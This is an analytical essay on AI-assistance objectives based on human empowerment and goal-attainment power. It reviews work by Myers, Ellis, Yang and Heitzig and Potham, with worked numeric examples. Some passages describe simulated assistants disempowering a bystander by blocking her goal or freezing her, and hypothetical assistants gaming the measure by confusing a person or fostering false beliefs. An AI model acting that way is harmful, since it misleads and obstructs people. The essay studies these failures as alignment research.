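Suppose a cook and an assistant share a kitchen. The overall chance that soup will be ready in ten steps is 10%, but it is 40% if the cook has just added an onion. When she adds an onion and the soup follows, the ratio of the second probability to the first is 4, and its base-2 logarithm gives 2 bits. The assistant therefore gets more reward when it makes the cook's actions have more effect on what happens next.

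Myers and colleagues tested this in *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players prepare dishes together. In a layout called Cramped Room, the team scored 91.33 on average with the new assistant, 69.26 with one that acted at random, 39.24 with one that inferred the player's reward, and 5.13 with one based on Du and colleagues' method. Because the two rival methods did worse than acting at random, the random assistant is the fairest comparison. The new assistant beat it by 32% in Cramped Room, and by 21% (72.00 against 59.36) and 40% (8.40 against 6.02) in two other layouts.

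In one game, the assistant waited until its partner put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. The measure rewards following the partner's lead in this way. The partner was a program that imitated human play, and Myers and colleagues list the lack of experiments with real people among the paper's limitations. Another limitation is that the assistant and the person share one description of the state of the world. An assistant that could restrict what it observed might raise its own score without helping anyone.

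### Does more influence mean more of what she wants?

The paper also has a theorem that connects effective empowerment to the reward a person gets. For γ close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J.

*J* is her reward on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the aims she might have. β is the rationality parameter, and *e* is about 2.718. If β is 5, effective empowerment of 0.25 (in units based on natural logarithms) means her average reward is at least 0.27, and effective empowerment of 0.04 means it is at least 0.11.

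This sets a floor under her reward. An assistant that increases her empowerment raises the floor, but doesn't necessarily raise her reward. Her reward could fall from 0.6 to 0.4 while the floor rises from 0.11 to 0.27.

The theorem relies on four assumptions:

1. The person is Boltzmann-rational.
2. Her possible aims are spread evenly over all the states of the world.
3. Given enough time, she could reach any state.
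4. The measure looks far into the future.

The first assumption matters most for options that people do not understand. In the theorem, the person's chance of taking an action depends on that action's true long-run value, given what the assistant will do. So she makes mistakes, but she has no false beliefs about where her actions lead. The theorem doesn't cover the villager at the river or, presumably, anyone whose results depend on AI systems' plans that she cannot understand.

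The second assumption would mean that a person is equally likely to want any outcome. Most people care about a few outcomes much more than the rest, and some of their aims reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of where to go on holiday after deciding to have a child. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage the family from having a child for that reason.

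The proof relies on a limit: over a long enough period, a person's actions give an observer no more information about the distant future than about what she wants. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions reveal what she wants only if she tends to choose what serves her aims, so a lot of information implies a certain amount of reward.

The last of these steps appears to have a gap. An intermediate result shows that the information is at most (β/e)². The proof then replaces this limit with (β/e × average reward)², because the reward never exceeds 1. But multiplying by a number below 1 lowers the limit, so the new limit does not follow from the old one. Suppose a person chooses once between two actions, one worth 1 to her and the other worth 0, and an observer does not know which she prefers. At β = 1, her action carries 0.111 units of information about her preference, but the new limit is only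 0.072. This example involves one choice and the theorem concerns long periods, so the theorem might still be true, but the printed proof does not seem to establish it.

### Back to the buttons

The two measures differ on the panel, where a person presses once and the result is permanent. A person who presses blank buttons at random makes every outcome equally likely, so her effective empowerment over one step is the full 10 bits. If another person has labeled buttons and always presses the one that waters the garden, an observer who knows her habit learns nothing from hearing which button she pressed, so her effective empowerment is zero.

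| Person at the panel | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Chance of getting what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, presses at random | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0.1% |
| Labels, always wants the garden watered | 10 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| Labels, wants the garden watered nine days in ten and a song on the tenth | 10 bits | 0.47 bits | 100% |
| Labels, equally likely to want any outcome | 10 bits | 10 bits | 100% |

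The table assumes that people with labels have time to read them and never press the wrong button. Channel capacity is the same in every row. Effective empowerment varies, but it depends on how varied and unpredictable a person's presses are, which has little to do with whether she gets what she wants. It fully counts influence she exercises without knowing what the buttons do, but leaves out the 1,023 labelled buttons she could use but doesn't.

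This could give an assistant a bad incentive. The person in the third row scores 0.47 bits, but she would score 10 if the assistant peeled off the labels and she began pressing buttons at random. Her score would fall to zero if she instead pressed, say, the same blank button every day, but the measure contains no penalty for confusing her.

The last row is the most favourable to effective empowerment, because a person with varied aims and good labels rightly gets a high score, but the person pressing blindly gets the same score. A measure would have to compare what each person wants with what she gets to distinguish the two.

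This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns long periods in which every state stays within reach. Over such periods, the effect of a single action eventually disappears and only a person's continuing aims affect the future. On the panel, the first press decides everything that follows. Under the theorem's conditions, a person who pressed at random forever would have almost no effective empowerment, because the theorem's limit shrinks to zero as β does. How much the panel's result matters in practice therefore depends on how far ahead an assistant looks and how many of the person's actions are irreversible.

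### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code. These assistants often write too much, and a programmer who accepts a long suggestion then spends time repairing the part based on a wrong guess about her intentions. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

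They used a one-step version of the measure, the information that the next piece of text a person writes carries about the text that follows. This can never exceed the uncertainty about what she will write next:

I(next text ; later text) ≤ H(next text).

If a language model can easily predict what a programmer will write, writing it gives her little influence over how the program turns out. So the training method takes an existing program, cuts it off at a random point and finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. The assistant learns to suggest that continuation and no more. The method requires no ratings from people. A language model wrote the training programs, which were solutions to 4,138 competition problems.

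In a simulation, another language model played the programmer on 554 problems. With one of the three assistant models, the new method more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. In that test, the assistant had learned to continue only while the whole continuation had a probability above about 80%.

Eighteen people then tried a looser version, with a threshold of about 6%, which participants in a pilot study had tended to prefer. Each spent 25 minutes on a programming problem without help and 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The comparison assistant was the same model without the special training, limited to short suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% for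 the comparison assistant, and later deleted fewer accepted characters per suggestion (9.56 against 12.91). The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long.

These figures show that participants preferred an assistant that interrupted them less and left more of the writing to them, but do not measure whether they solved more problems. The preference also has a simpler explanation than empowerment. Participants rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from either assistant, so they may just have liked having fewer to read.

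The method also treats all uncertainty about the next step as a decision that belongs to the programmer. Suppose an expert and a beginner are each choosing between the same eight ways to store some data. The expert knows what each would mean for the rest of the program, but the beginner doesn't know what any of the eight names means. If the language model gives all eight the same probability, the uncertainty is 3 bits in both cases, and the assistant stops. That suits the expert, but the beginner gets no explanation when one would help her most.

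There is some evidence that effective empowerment goes along with competence. Ellis and colleagues cite 2025 work by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner that found a high correlation between the effective empowerment of language-model agents and their success on web tasks. This correlation is plausible for agents that pursue many different tasks and understand the controls, like the person in the last row of the table. The finding is less informative about agents that act at random or have only one habit.

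### When the measure includes a bystander

All of these assistants serve one person at a time. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant is not trying to help. They simulated a user and a bystander on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Each walked towards a goal and received a new one on arrival. The assistant either maximised the user's empowerment or inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

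Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if her empowerment over an episode is lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how many led to disempowerment:

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
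| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no reason to harm the bystander, since her empowerment played no part in their training. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal square and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

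The gap between the two objectives was statistically significant only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated her movements as noise that got in the user's way. The other assistant had less reason to do this, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

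They also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment in 110 further layouts. Maximising the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced how often the user reached her goals. Somebody therefore has to decide how much weight to give each person, because the measure doesn't determine this.

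The experiment also shows how hard it is to measure empowerment from behaviour. Yang and colleagues, like Myers and colleagues, define empowerment by what people actually do. But their simulated people planned the shortest route to a goal, and if someone always takes the same route from a given square, an observer learns almost nothing from her moves. Taken literally, the definition would score her close to zero even if she reached every goal. Their program avoids this by estimating empowerment from random moves. It tries each possible first move, lets everyone move at random for two more steps and records where the person ends up. This detects a box that blocks her way, but it gives a bystander who has no idea how to reach her goal the same score as one who knows the shortest route.

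## How can a measure of power allow for human error and ignorance?

A measure of power would have to include what a bystander would do if she wanted to reach her goal, in order to distinguish one who knows the way from one who is lost. Heitzig and Potham designed such a measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For each of many goals a person might have, they model how she would pursue it and calculate how likely she would be to succeed. They then combine the results into one number, in bits. In their 2026 paper, they revised the measure and derived most of it from a list of axioms. Both versions measure *goal-attainment power*, which rises with the number of goals a person would reach and with how reliably she would reach them.

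### From a list of goals to a number of bits

A goal here is a set of states of the world. "The garden is wet" covers every state in which the garden is wet, whether the water came from a sprinkler or a cloud. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the goals the person might have. The AI system does not need to know which of them she has now.
2. For each goal, describe how she would behave if she had it, as a probability for each action in each situation.
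3. Calculate her chance *C* of reaching each goal, counting later success for somewhat less.
4. Raise each *C* to the power ζ, add up the results and take the logarithm.

In the third step, *C* is 1 if the goal already holds, and 0 if everything has ended without it. Otherwise it depends on what could happen next:

C(s) = γ · (average of C(s′) over the possible next states s′).

The average depends on the person's modelled behaviour and on how the AI system and everyone else behave. The factor γ is slightly below 1. If it is 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in ten steps has a *C* of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If she has only a 90% chance of reaching it at that point, *C* is about 0.81.

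The fourth step gives her individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where the sum runs over every goal g on the list.

The exponent ζ is the *reliability preference*. If she can reach any one of *k* goals at once and with certainty, *I* is log₂ k, so 1,024 labelled buttons are worth 10 bits, the same as their channel capacity. If she has the same chance *p* of reaching each of *k* goals, the formula becomes

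I = log₂ k + ζ · log₂ p.

The second term is negative whenever *p* is below 1, and this is how error and ignorance lower the score.

### Which axioms lead to this formula?

Seven axioms support the fourth step. Four of them together require a measure of power to convert each *C* into some number, add up the numbers and perhaps rescale the total. Under these four axioms, power depends only on the chances of success, not on which goals they belong to, and it rises smoothly whenever any one of the chances rises. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which one gives more power, and adding a goal that the person has no chance of reaching does not change the person's power.

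The exponent ζ is named after the axiom that requires it to be greater than 1. Under this axiom, power must rise when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of watering the garden if she wants to and a 50% chance of playing a song if she wants that. If these chances change to 60% and 40%, their total stays the same, but her power must rise. With ζ = 1, the sum is 1 in both cases, while with ζ = 2 it rises from 0.50 to 0.52.

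Another axiom requires that the ranking of a person's situations stay the same if all her chances shrink by the same factor, as they do when everything takes one step longer. This leaves only powers of *C*. The last axiom requires power to add up across unrelated situations, which leads to the logarithm. For example, a panel with 4 goals beside an unrelated panel with 8 gives 32 combinations, and log₂ 32 is 5 bits, the sum of 2 bits for the first panel and 3 for the second.

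The axioms for *C* itself are less restrictive and allow several ways of treating risk and delay. Heitzig and Potham say they chose a discounted probability because it is the simplest.

The preference for reliability is a value judgement that not everyone would accept. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of getting a song to play when she wants one and a 40% chance of getting an ambulance when she wants one. At ζ = 2 her power is −0.32 bits. If an assistant makes the song certain but cuts the chance of an ambulance to 20%, her power rises to 0.06 bits. Few people would call that an improvement. The result also depends on weighting the two goals equally, so a designer could avoid it by giving the ambulance more weight.

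The derivation also has a gap. The 2026 paper requires every state of the world to satisfy at least one goal on the list, so a person always has a *C* of 1 for some goal she has already attained. The axiom about delay covers cases where all her chances shrink by the same factor, but then none of them could still be 1. Taken literally, the axiom therefore never applies and cannot rule out other formulas. Restricting it to goals she has not yet attained would probably repair the argument, and seems to be the intended reading.

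### Scores for the button panel

The example below applies the formula to the one-press panel of 1,024 buttons. It assumes that each outcome is a separate goal, that the delay is too short to matter, and that the people who make errors are Boltzmann-rational and value the outcome they want at 1 and every other outcome at 0.

| Person at the panel | Chance of getting what she wants | Channel capacity | Power at ζ = 1 | Power at ζ = 2 |
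|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, never errs | 100% | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Labels, β = 10 | 96% | 10 bits | 9.9 bits | 9.9 bits |
| Labels, β = 5 | 13% | 10 bits | 7.0 bits | 4.0 bits |
| No labels, presses at random | 0.1% | 10 bits | 0 bits | −10 bits |

In the last row each goal has a chance of 1/k, and the formula reduces to

I = (1 − ζ) · log₂ k.

So goal-attainment power depends on whether the buttons are labelled, while channel capacity does not. It also avoids the main problem with effective empowerment, which is that a person who has labels and waters the garden every day gets a score of zero. Her goal-attainment power is 10 bits, because she would have pressed a different button if she had wanted something else.

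Heitzig and Potham justify choosing ζ = 2 because it puts full control and pure chance at equal distances from zero. Someone who fully controls which of *k* outcomes occurs scores log₂ k. If one outcome will occur whatever anyone does, she scores 0. If chance alone picks the outcome, she scores −log₂ k at ζ = 2. They describe these as cases in which the person has all the power, nobody has any, and nature has it all.

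Oddly, this symmetry means that a machine that plays the same song whatever she does scores 0 bits, so it leaves her with more measured power than the blank panel. If she is equally likely to want each of the 1,024 outcomes, both machines give her what she wants 0.1% of the time. Their scores differ only because the song is certain. The blank panel's negative score also depends on leaving the starting state off the list of goals, although the paper's rule would include it. If "no button pressed" is added as a goal, which she has already attained, the blank panel scores about 0.001 bits at ζ = 2, and the panel with labels still scores about 10.

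The formula can account for trial and error, which Du and colleagues' version of empowerment leaves out. Suppose the person at the blank panel can undo each press and never tries the same button twice. With γ = 0.99 per press, her discounted chance of reaching any particular goal is about 9.7%, which gives 3.3 bits at ζ = 2. With γ = 0.999, it is about 63%, which gives 8.6 bits. The missing labels therefore reduce her power more when delays are discounted more heavily.

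A person can have a high score without having effective options. The person in the third row of the table gets what she wants only 13% of the time, yet at ζ = 2 she scores as much as someone who can choose among 16 outcomes with certainty. Halving the chance of success at ζ = 2 has the same effect as dividing the number of goals by four, so many unreliable goals can score as high as a few reliable ones. A larger ζ gives unreliable goals less weight, and at ζ = 4 the same person scores −1.9 bits. Errors also tend to increase as a menu grows, so extra options can eventually lower the score.

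### How it relates to channel capacity

For a person who never errs, goal-attainment power and channel capacity are closely related. Suppose she makes one choice, each outcome is a separate goal, and ζ is 1. Heitzig and Potham prove that her goal-attainment power is at least as large as her channel capacity, and that the two are equal when each button always produces the same outcome. If she has two buttons that each do what their label says 90% of the time and the opposite otherwise, her channel capacity is 0.53 bits and her goal-attainment power is log₂ (0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits.

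For larger values of ζ, the proof uses a modified capacity that subtracts a penalty for unpredictable results:

max over p(a) of [ I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) · H(S′ | A) ].

Here I(A; S′) is mutual information, not individual power. Goal-attainment power is also at least as large as this modified capacity. With the two unreliable buttons and ζ = 2, the modified capacity is 0.06 bits and her power is 0.70.

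None of this holds for a person who makes mistakes. Her errors lower her goal-attainment power but not the capacity, so the power can fall below the capacity, as in the lower rows of the table. The proof covers only one-step choices, but Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar results hold for longer sequences.

### What would she do if she wanted this?

The answer now depends on the second step, the description of how a person would behave given each goal. The 2026 formula works with any such description. A modeller could state that the villager who wants to keep her wells full will press "divert the river into the eastern channel" nineteen times in twenty. Her chance of keeping the wells full is then 5%, and the calculation doesn't assume that she knows what the river will do. But someone first has to find out how often she would press it.

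Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper offers a recipe for producing such figures. It starts with a mixture of habit and deliberate choice:

P(a) = ν · P_habit(a) + (1 − ν) · P_Boltzmann(a).

With probability ν, the person does what she usually does. Otherwise, she compares her options and makes a Boltzmann-rational choice with parameter β. Suppose she faces four labelled buttons, ν is 0.2, β is 3, and her habit is to press the top one. She gets the top outcome 90% of the time when she wants it, and any other outcome 70% of the time when she wants that one. Her power at ζ = 2 is 1.17 bits, compared with 2 bits for someone who never errs, so her four options are equivalent to about 2.3 reliable ones.

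The rationality parameter β may differ between situations. A person might have a high β in a quiet room after a night's sleep and a low one in an emergency. An AI system that tried to raise her power would then have a reason to bring decisions to her when she can think clearly.

To compare her options, the person also needs expectations about others. The recipe gives her beliefs about what other people will do, which may come from social norms and may be wrong. A driver keeps to the right because she expects oncoming drivers to do the same. Toward the AI system she is much more cautious. She assumes that it will take whichever action is worst for her among those it has not ruled out. The value she places on an action is therefore

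Q(a) is the lowest chance of success that the AI system could still leave her with, averaged over what she expects other people to do.

Suppose an AI system can perform task A or task B, and gives a person two unlabelled buttons. It secretly plans to do A if she presses the left button and B if she presses the right. She wants A. As far as she knows, either button might lead to B, so both have a value of zero and she picks one at random. Her actual chance of success is 50% whichever task she wants, so her power is −1 bit at ζ = 2. If the system had committed to what each button does, and she never erred, her power would be 1 bit. This gives the system a reason to label the buttons.

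Heitzig and Potham say they assume this caution because of the incentives it creates, not because it is realistic. The assumption makes sense in an objective for an AI system, but it weakens the claim that the objective measures how much power a person has. Someone who has used a lift for years expects it to stop at her floor, even without a guarantee. A model in which she expected the worst would underestimate her power. The 2026 formula allows for this kind of learning, because a person's modelled behaviour can depend on what the system has done before.

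### Why her own estimate is kept apart from the system's

In the example with two unlabelled buttons, the person estimates her chance of success as zero, but it is really 50%. The 2025 paper uses her estimate to predict how she behaves and the system's estimate to measure how much power she has.

If the system used its own estimate for both purposes, the modelled person would choose as though she knew its secret plan. She would press the left button to get A, and the blank buttons would score as highly as labelled ones. The theorem by Myers and colleagues has the same limitation. Using only her own estimate would instead make her power depend on her confidence, so an assistant could raise her power by flattering her.

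Keeping the estimates apart also means a person can gain power through a false belief. Heitzig and Potham's two-person example could describe farmers who share a stream. Each can open her sluice halfway or fully. If both open fully, each has a 1 in 6 chance of saving her crop. If only one opens fully, she is certain to save hers and the other has a 1 in 3 chance. If both open halfway, each has a 3 in 4 chance. Suppose the AI system lets each farmer believe that the other will open fully. Each then opens halfway, expecting a 1 in 3 chance of saving her crop, but actually has a 3 in 4 chance.

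For a system designed to increase both farmers' power, this is better than telling them the truth, which would lead to one certain success and one 1-in-3 chance. The farmers end up with more measured power because they misunderstand each other. It is doubtful that this is really power, since neither farmer could plan on it. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false expectations about other people, which would make the system less likely to create them.

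The basic recipe leaves out other kinds of ignorance. Unlike the villager at the river, the modelled person knows the present state of the world and how her actions change it, apart from what other people and the AI system will do. An extended version gives each person only a record of what she has observed, from which she works out what state the world might be in. The wiring of a blank panel could be one of the things she has not observed. But this version appears to use her beliefs about the state of the world even when it calculates her real chance of success, so it would handle missing information better than false information. It also assumes that she draws the right conclusions from what she has seen, so it can represent the errors of a beginner who cannot find a forced checkmate only through β.

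Allowing for error can give the model more than one answer. When situations can repeat, what a person does now depends on how well she expects to choose later. If she expects to choose badly, her options look less valuable, and she takes less care in choosing among them. Heitzig and Potham describe a simple case with two states in which, for some values of β, there are three consistent descriptions of the same person. In one she is pessimistic and in another she is optimistic, and in both her expectations lead her to choose as well or as badly as she expected.

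### Non-obstruction, an earlier use of the same idea

AI safety researchers had already used the question of what a person would do for each goal to define *non-obstruction*. An AI system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if turning it on does not make the person worse off for any of them:

V(g | system on) ≥ V(g | system off), for every goal g in the set.

*V* is how well a person would do if she had goal *g*, given how she would really pursue it, so the definition allows for her limited abilities. A system that can talk every customer into the same phone contract obstructs those who would have been better off with another one, even though every contract remains on sale. The same system would not obstruct someone who saw through the sales talk, because she would lose nothing.

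Non-obstruction is assessed separately for each goal, not by adding goals up. Suppose a person has a panel with one labelled button, which waters her garden, and 1,023 blank ones. A system labels all the blank buttons but removes the one for the garden. Her goal-attainment power rises enormously, but the system has obstructed her, because she can no longer water the garden when she wants to. Some people would see this as an advantage of non-obstruction, since nobody has to weigh the garden against what the other buttons do. But it also means a single loss outweighs any number of gains.

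The comparison with "off" can be hard to define. If the person would turn on a very similar system when this one is off, the two cases will look alike even if both systems harm her. One remedy is to compare the system with what she could achieve by her own efforts over a limited period, such as a month.

Advocates of non-obstruction offered it as a way to think about AI systems, and did not expect to be able to write down how people would behave for every goal. Carey and Everitt later analysed it formally in *Human Control* (2023), together with *shutdown instructability*, a form of the requirement that an AI system follow human instructions without inappropriately influencing the person who gives them.

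### A robot, a key and a locked door

The 2025 paper tested goal-attainment power in one small simulation, with ζ set to 2 and γ set to 0.99. A robot and a simulated person moved on a grid, and a locked door that the person could not open stood between her and the square she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square she wanted, so every open square counted as a possible goal.

The robot first learned how the person would behave for each possible goal. It then held that behaviour fixed and learned which of its own actions would increase her power over time. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

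Opening the door increased her power because it gave her access to more squares. For example, going from 10 reachable squares to 30 would raise her power from about 3.3 to 4.9 bits, ignoring errors and delay. The robot also learned to clear the path, which shows that the measure can reward a series of helpful steps without a separate reward for each.

Like Du and colleagues' grid experiment, this one is weak evidence about human error and ignorance, because the simulated person could use practically every square she could reach. A robot that maximised channel capacity would also have had good reason to open the door, and the experiment did not compare the two objectives. No real people took part. A more informative test would let the robot choose between opening a second door and putting up a sign showing the person where the first one led. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale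 estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper.

### The answer depends on the model of the person

The formula contains no information about what people understand, so the score depends on how the person's behaviour is modelled. At ζ = 2, the blank panel scores −10 bits if the model assumes she guesses and 10 bits if it assumes she always finds the right button. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world, and so lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave.

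Heitzig and Potham hoped to limit this problem by relying mostly on the structure of the world, such as which actions lead to which states, because a machine can learn that more easily than it can learn what things mean to people. But the two panels differ in what their labels mean to the person reading them. In the basic 2025 recipe, the modelled person automatically takes into account any action the AI system has committed itself to, so a label in a language she cannot read would work as well as one in a language she can. They acknowledge that a system usually cannot communicate every detail of a complicated plan, but the basic equations do not include a test of whether she has understood it.

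The measure is still useful because a modeller who uses it has to state how people will behave, and others can check that statement against what people do. With channel capacity, there is no comparable statement to check. But the measure can only be as accurate as the model, and both overestimating and underestimating a person's abilities can matter.

### How many goals is a thousand songs?

The score also depends on how someone divides up the goals. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,024 buttons play different songs, and the other 24 do things such as calling an ambulance or sending money. An assistant can label either the songs or the other 24 buttons, but not both. The person knows which group is which, and guesses within the group that has no labels. At ζ = 2 her power is:

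| Labelled buttons | Each song is a goal | "Music" is one goal |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 songs | 10.0 bits | 0.1 bits |
| The other 24 | 4.6 bits | 4.6 bits |

For the same panel and the same person, the assistant should label the songs if each song is a separate goal, but the other 24 if music is a single goal.

Dividing a goal more finely can also lower the score. Suppose she can always have music, but the machine picks one of eight songs at random. Her power is 0 bits if "music" is the only goal on the list, but −3 bits at ζ = 2 if each song is a separate goal, because she cannot rely on hearing any particular one. At ζ = 1 it would be 0 bits either way.

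The measure would barely distinguish the panel with labels from the one without if it included every goal that anyone could have, though including them all might seem fairer. On the panel, a goal would then be any nonempty set of outcomes, such as "the garden is wet or a song plays", and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 such sets. With labels and no errors, the person can satisfy all of them and scores 1,024 bits. Without labels, she still scores about 1,022 bits at ζ = 2. Most of these goals are so broad that roughly half the buttons would satisfy them, so pressing at random succeeds about half the time.

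The 2025 paper suggests choosing goals that do not overlap, so that each possible course of events satisfies exactly one of them. This prevents the problem with broad goals but does not settle whether music counts as one goal or a thousand. Heitzig and Potham also consider making every state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list of goals. The number of goals then depends on how finely the system's model divides the world into states. Their 2025 paper had warned that defining goals as single states would cause problems when someone made the model more detailed. Carter faced a similar difficulty when he divided space and time into units to measure freedom, and so did the economists who counted a red car and a blue car as two options.

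A measure could also weight each goal by how likely people are to have it. The weight that people give to music would then be divided among a thousand songs, and an ambulance could count for more than any one of them. Heitzig and Potham note that their formula could include such weights, and that the system could update them as it learned about a person. But setting the weights would require information about what people want, and goal-free assistance was meant to work without that information.

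## When do extra options leave a person with less power?

Suppose an AI system can decide how many buttons to put on a panel. Every button has a clear label and its own outcome, and each outcome counts as a separate goal. A system that maximised channel capacity would install as many buttons as it could. Heitzig and Potham argue that a system maximising goal-attainment power would stop at some number, because an error-prone person makes more mistakes on a bigger panel.

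Their argument uses a Boltzmann-rational chooser who values the outcome she wants at 1 and every other outcome at 0. On a panel of *k* buttons, the one she wants has a weight of e^β and the other k − 1 have a weight of 1 each. Her chance of pressing the right one is therefore

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

This chance is the same for every goal, so her power is

I = log₂ k + ζ · log₂ p.

Each new button raises the first term and lowers the second. Treating *k* as a continuous quantity and setting the slope to zero gives 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), so power is highest near

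k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

For a person with β = 3, e^β is about 20.1, and the formula gives these scores:

| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Power at ζ = 1 | Power at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 95% | 0.93 bits | 0.86 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 2.79 bits | 2.25 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 3.32 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 4.08 bits | 1.51 bits |
| 364 | 5% | 4.25 bits | 0.00 bits |
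| 1,024 | 1.9% | 4.30 bits | −1.40 bits |

At ζ = 2, her power peaks at 19 buttons and falls back to its single-button level at about 364, which is (e^β − 1)². With more buttons than that, she would have more power with no choice at all. At ζ = 1, her power never falls but levels off towards 4.33 bits, and going from 364 buttons to 1,024 adds only about 0.05 bits.

The person behaves identically in both columns. Whether extra options reduce her power or leave it unchanged depends on ζ, which represents how much the designer cares about reliability. Heitzig and Potham defend values above 1 by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own. The two situations score the same at ζ = 1, but most people would say the first gives more power. This comparison shows only that ζ should be above 1, not how far above, and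 the size of the best menu depends on the exact value. The best menu has about 191 buttons at ζ = 1.1 and 6 at ζ = 4.

### What the best menu is like

At the peak, the chance of pressing the right button is roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ, which is one half at ζ = 2. For a more careful person, the peak comes at a longer menu, but the odds are much the same. With β = 5, the best panel has 147 buttons, and she still presses the wrong one about half the time. The options on the "optimal" menu are therefore not effective by any ordinary standard.

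The formula can count an extra option as a loss of power for a person who makes many mistakes, even when the option helps her get what she wants. At ζ = 2, a second button raises her power only if she then picks the right one more than 71% of the time. If she picks correctly 70% of the time, the second button lowers her score from 0 to −0.03 bits, so the system would give her only one button. Yet if she is equally likely to want either outcome, the second button raises her chance of getting what she wants from 50% to 70%.

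The same thing happens on large panels. If she is equally likely to want any of 1,024 outcomes, she gets what she wants 1.0% of the time from a panel with 19 of them and 1.9% of the time from a panel with all of them. But if she only ever wants the original 19 outcomes, the additions cut her chance from 53% to 1.9%. So the loss is clearest for people who would never have wanted the new options, and a measure that ignores what people want can't be used to identify them.

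### Do mistakes really grow with the menu?

The result also depends on the assumption that each added button attracts as many mistakes as each existing one. Suppose a panel has two useful buttons, which a person with β = 3 presses correctly 95% of the time, and someone adds 98 buttons marked "does nothing". In the model, her chance of success drops to 17%. A real person would presumably notice that the 98 buttons are useless and ignore them.

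Boltzmann's formula can allow for this if the useless outcomes have a low enough value. At a value of −2 each, the 98 buttons would reduce her chance only to 94%. But goal-attainment power treats every outcome other than the goal as an equal failure, so under this measure a person who wants tea is as likely to choose poison by mistake as coffee. It also counts a near miss as a complete failure, though someone who wanted one recording of a song may hardly mind getting another.

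Elsewhere in their paper, Heitzig and Potham use a simpler model in which a person errs with a fixed probability. A third possibility is that she reads labels until her time runs out, like the person in the earlier example who could read 60 labels in thirty seconds. The three models give very different results at ζ = 2:

| How the person makes mistakes | 10 buttons | 60 buttons | 1,024 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
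| Boltzmann-rational, β = 3 | 2.25 bits | 1.95 bits | −1.40 bits |
| Reads 60 labels, then gives up | 3.32 bits | 5.91 bits | 1.81 bits |
| Errs 10% of the time on any panel | 3.02 bits | 5.60 bits | 9.70 bits |

If a person's error rate is fixed, their power keeps rising as the menu grows, but if their reading time is limited, it peaks at 60 buttons. The claim that a system that maximises people's power will avoid overwhelming them therefore holds only if its model of them includes errors that grow quickly enough with the number of options.

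Doubling the number of buttons adds one bit. At ζ = 2, this outweighs the extra mistakes if the person's chance of success stays above 71% of its earlier value. At ζ = 1, the chance must stay above half its earlier value. A designer could check this without a theory of error by counting how often people get what they wanted before and after a menu doubles in length. Experiments on choice overload are also relevant, though most measure something else.

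Even if the Boltzmann model is right, someone has to estimate β, and raising the estimate by 1 makes the best menu nearly three times as long. Suppose a system believes that β is 4 when it is really 3, and offers a person 54 options when 19 would be best. Her power falls only from 2.40 to 2.03 bits, because power changes fairly slowly with menu length near its peak, but her chance of getting what she wants roughly halves, from 53% to 27%.

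### Ten questions in place of 1,024 buttons

The number of options matters less if the person doesn't have to consider them all at once. Ten questions with two possible answers each can identify any one of 1,024 outcomes. The system might ask whether she wants something indoors or outdoors, then whether it concerns plants or people, and so on until one outcome remains.

If she answers each question with β = 3, she is right 95% of the time. She gets all ten right about 62% of the time, compared with a 1.9% chance of choosing correctly when the same 1,024 outcomes are on one panel. At ζ = 2, each question adds 0.86 bits to her power, the same as a panel with two buttons, for a total of 8.6 bits, compared with −1.40 bits for the single panel. If each question also delays her, with γ = 0.99, the total is about 8.3 bits.

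This calculation assumes that she takes equal care over every question. In Heitzig and Potham's model of a person, her care depends on how much each choice improves her chance of eventual success. Early in the sequence, a right answer improves that chance less because she may still go wrong later. With β = 3, she gets the first question right only 76% of the time and reaches the outcome she wants 28% of the time. Her power is 6.4 bits, so the questions still help a great deal.

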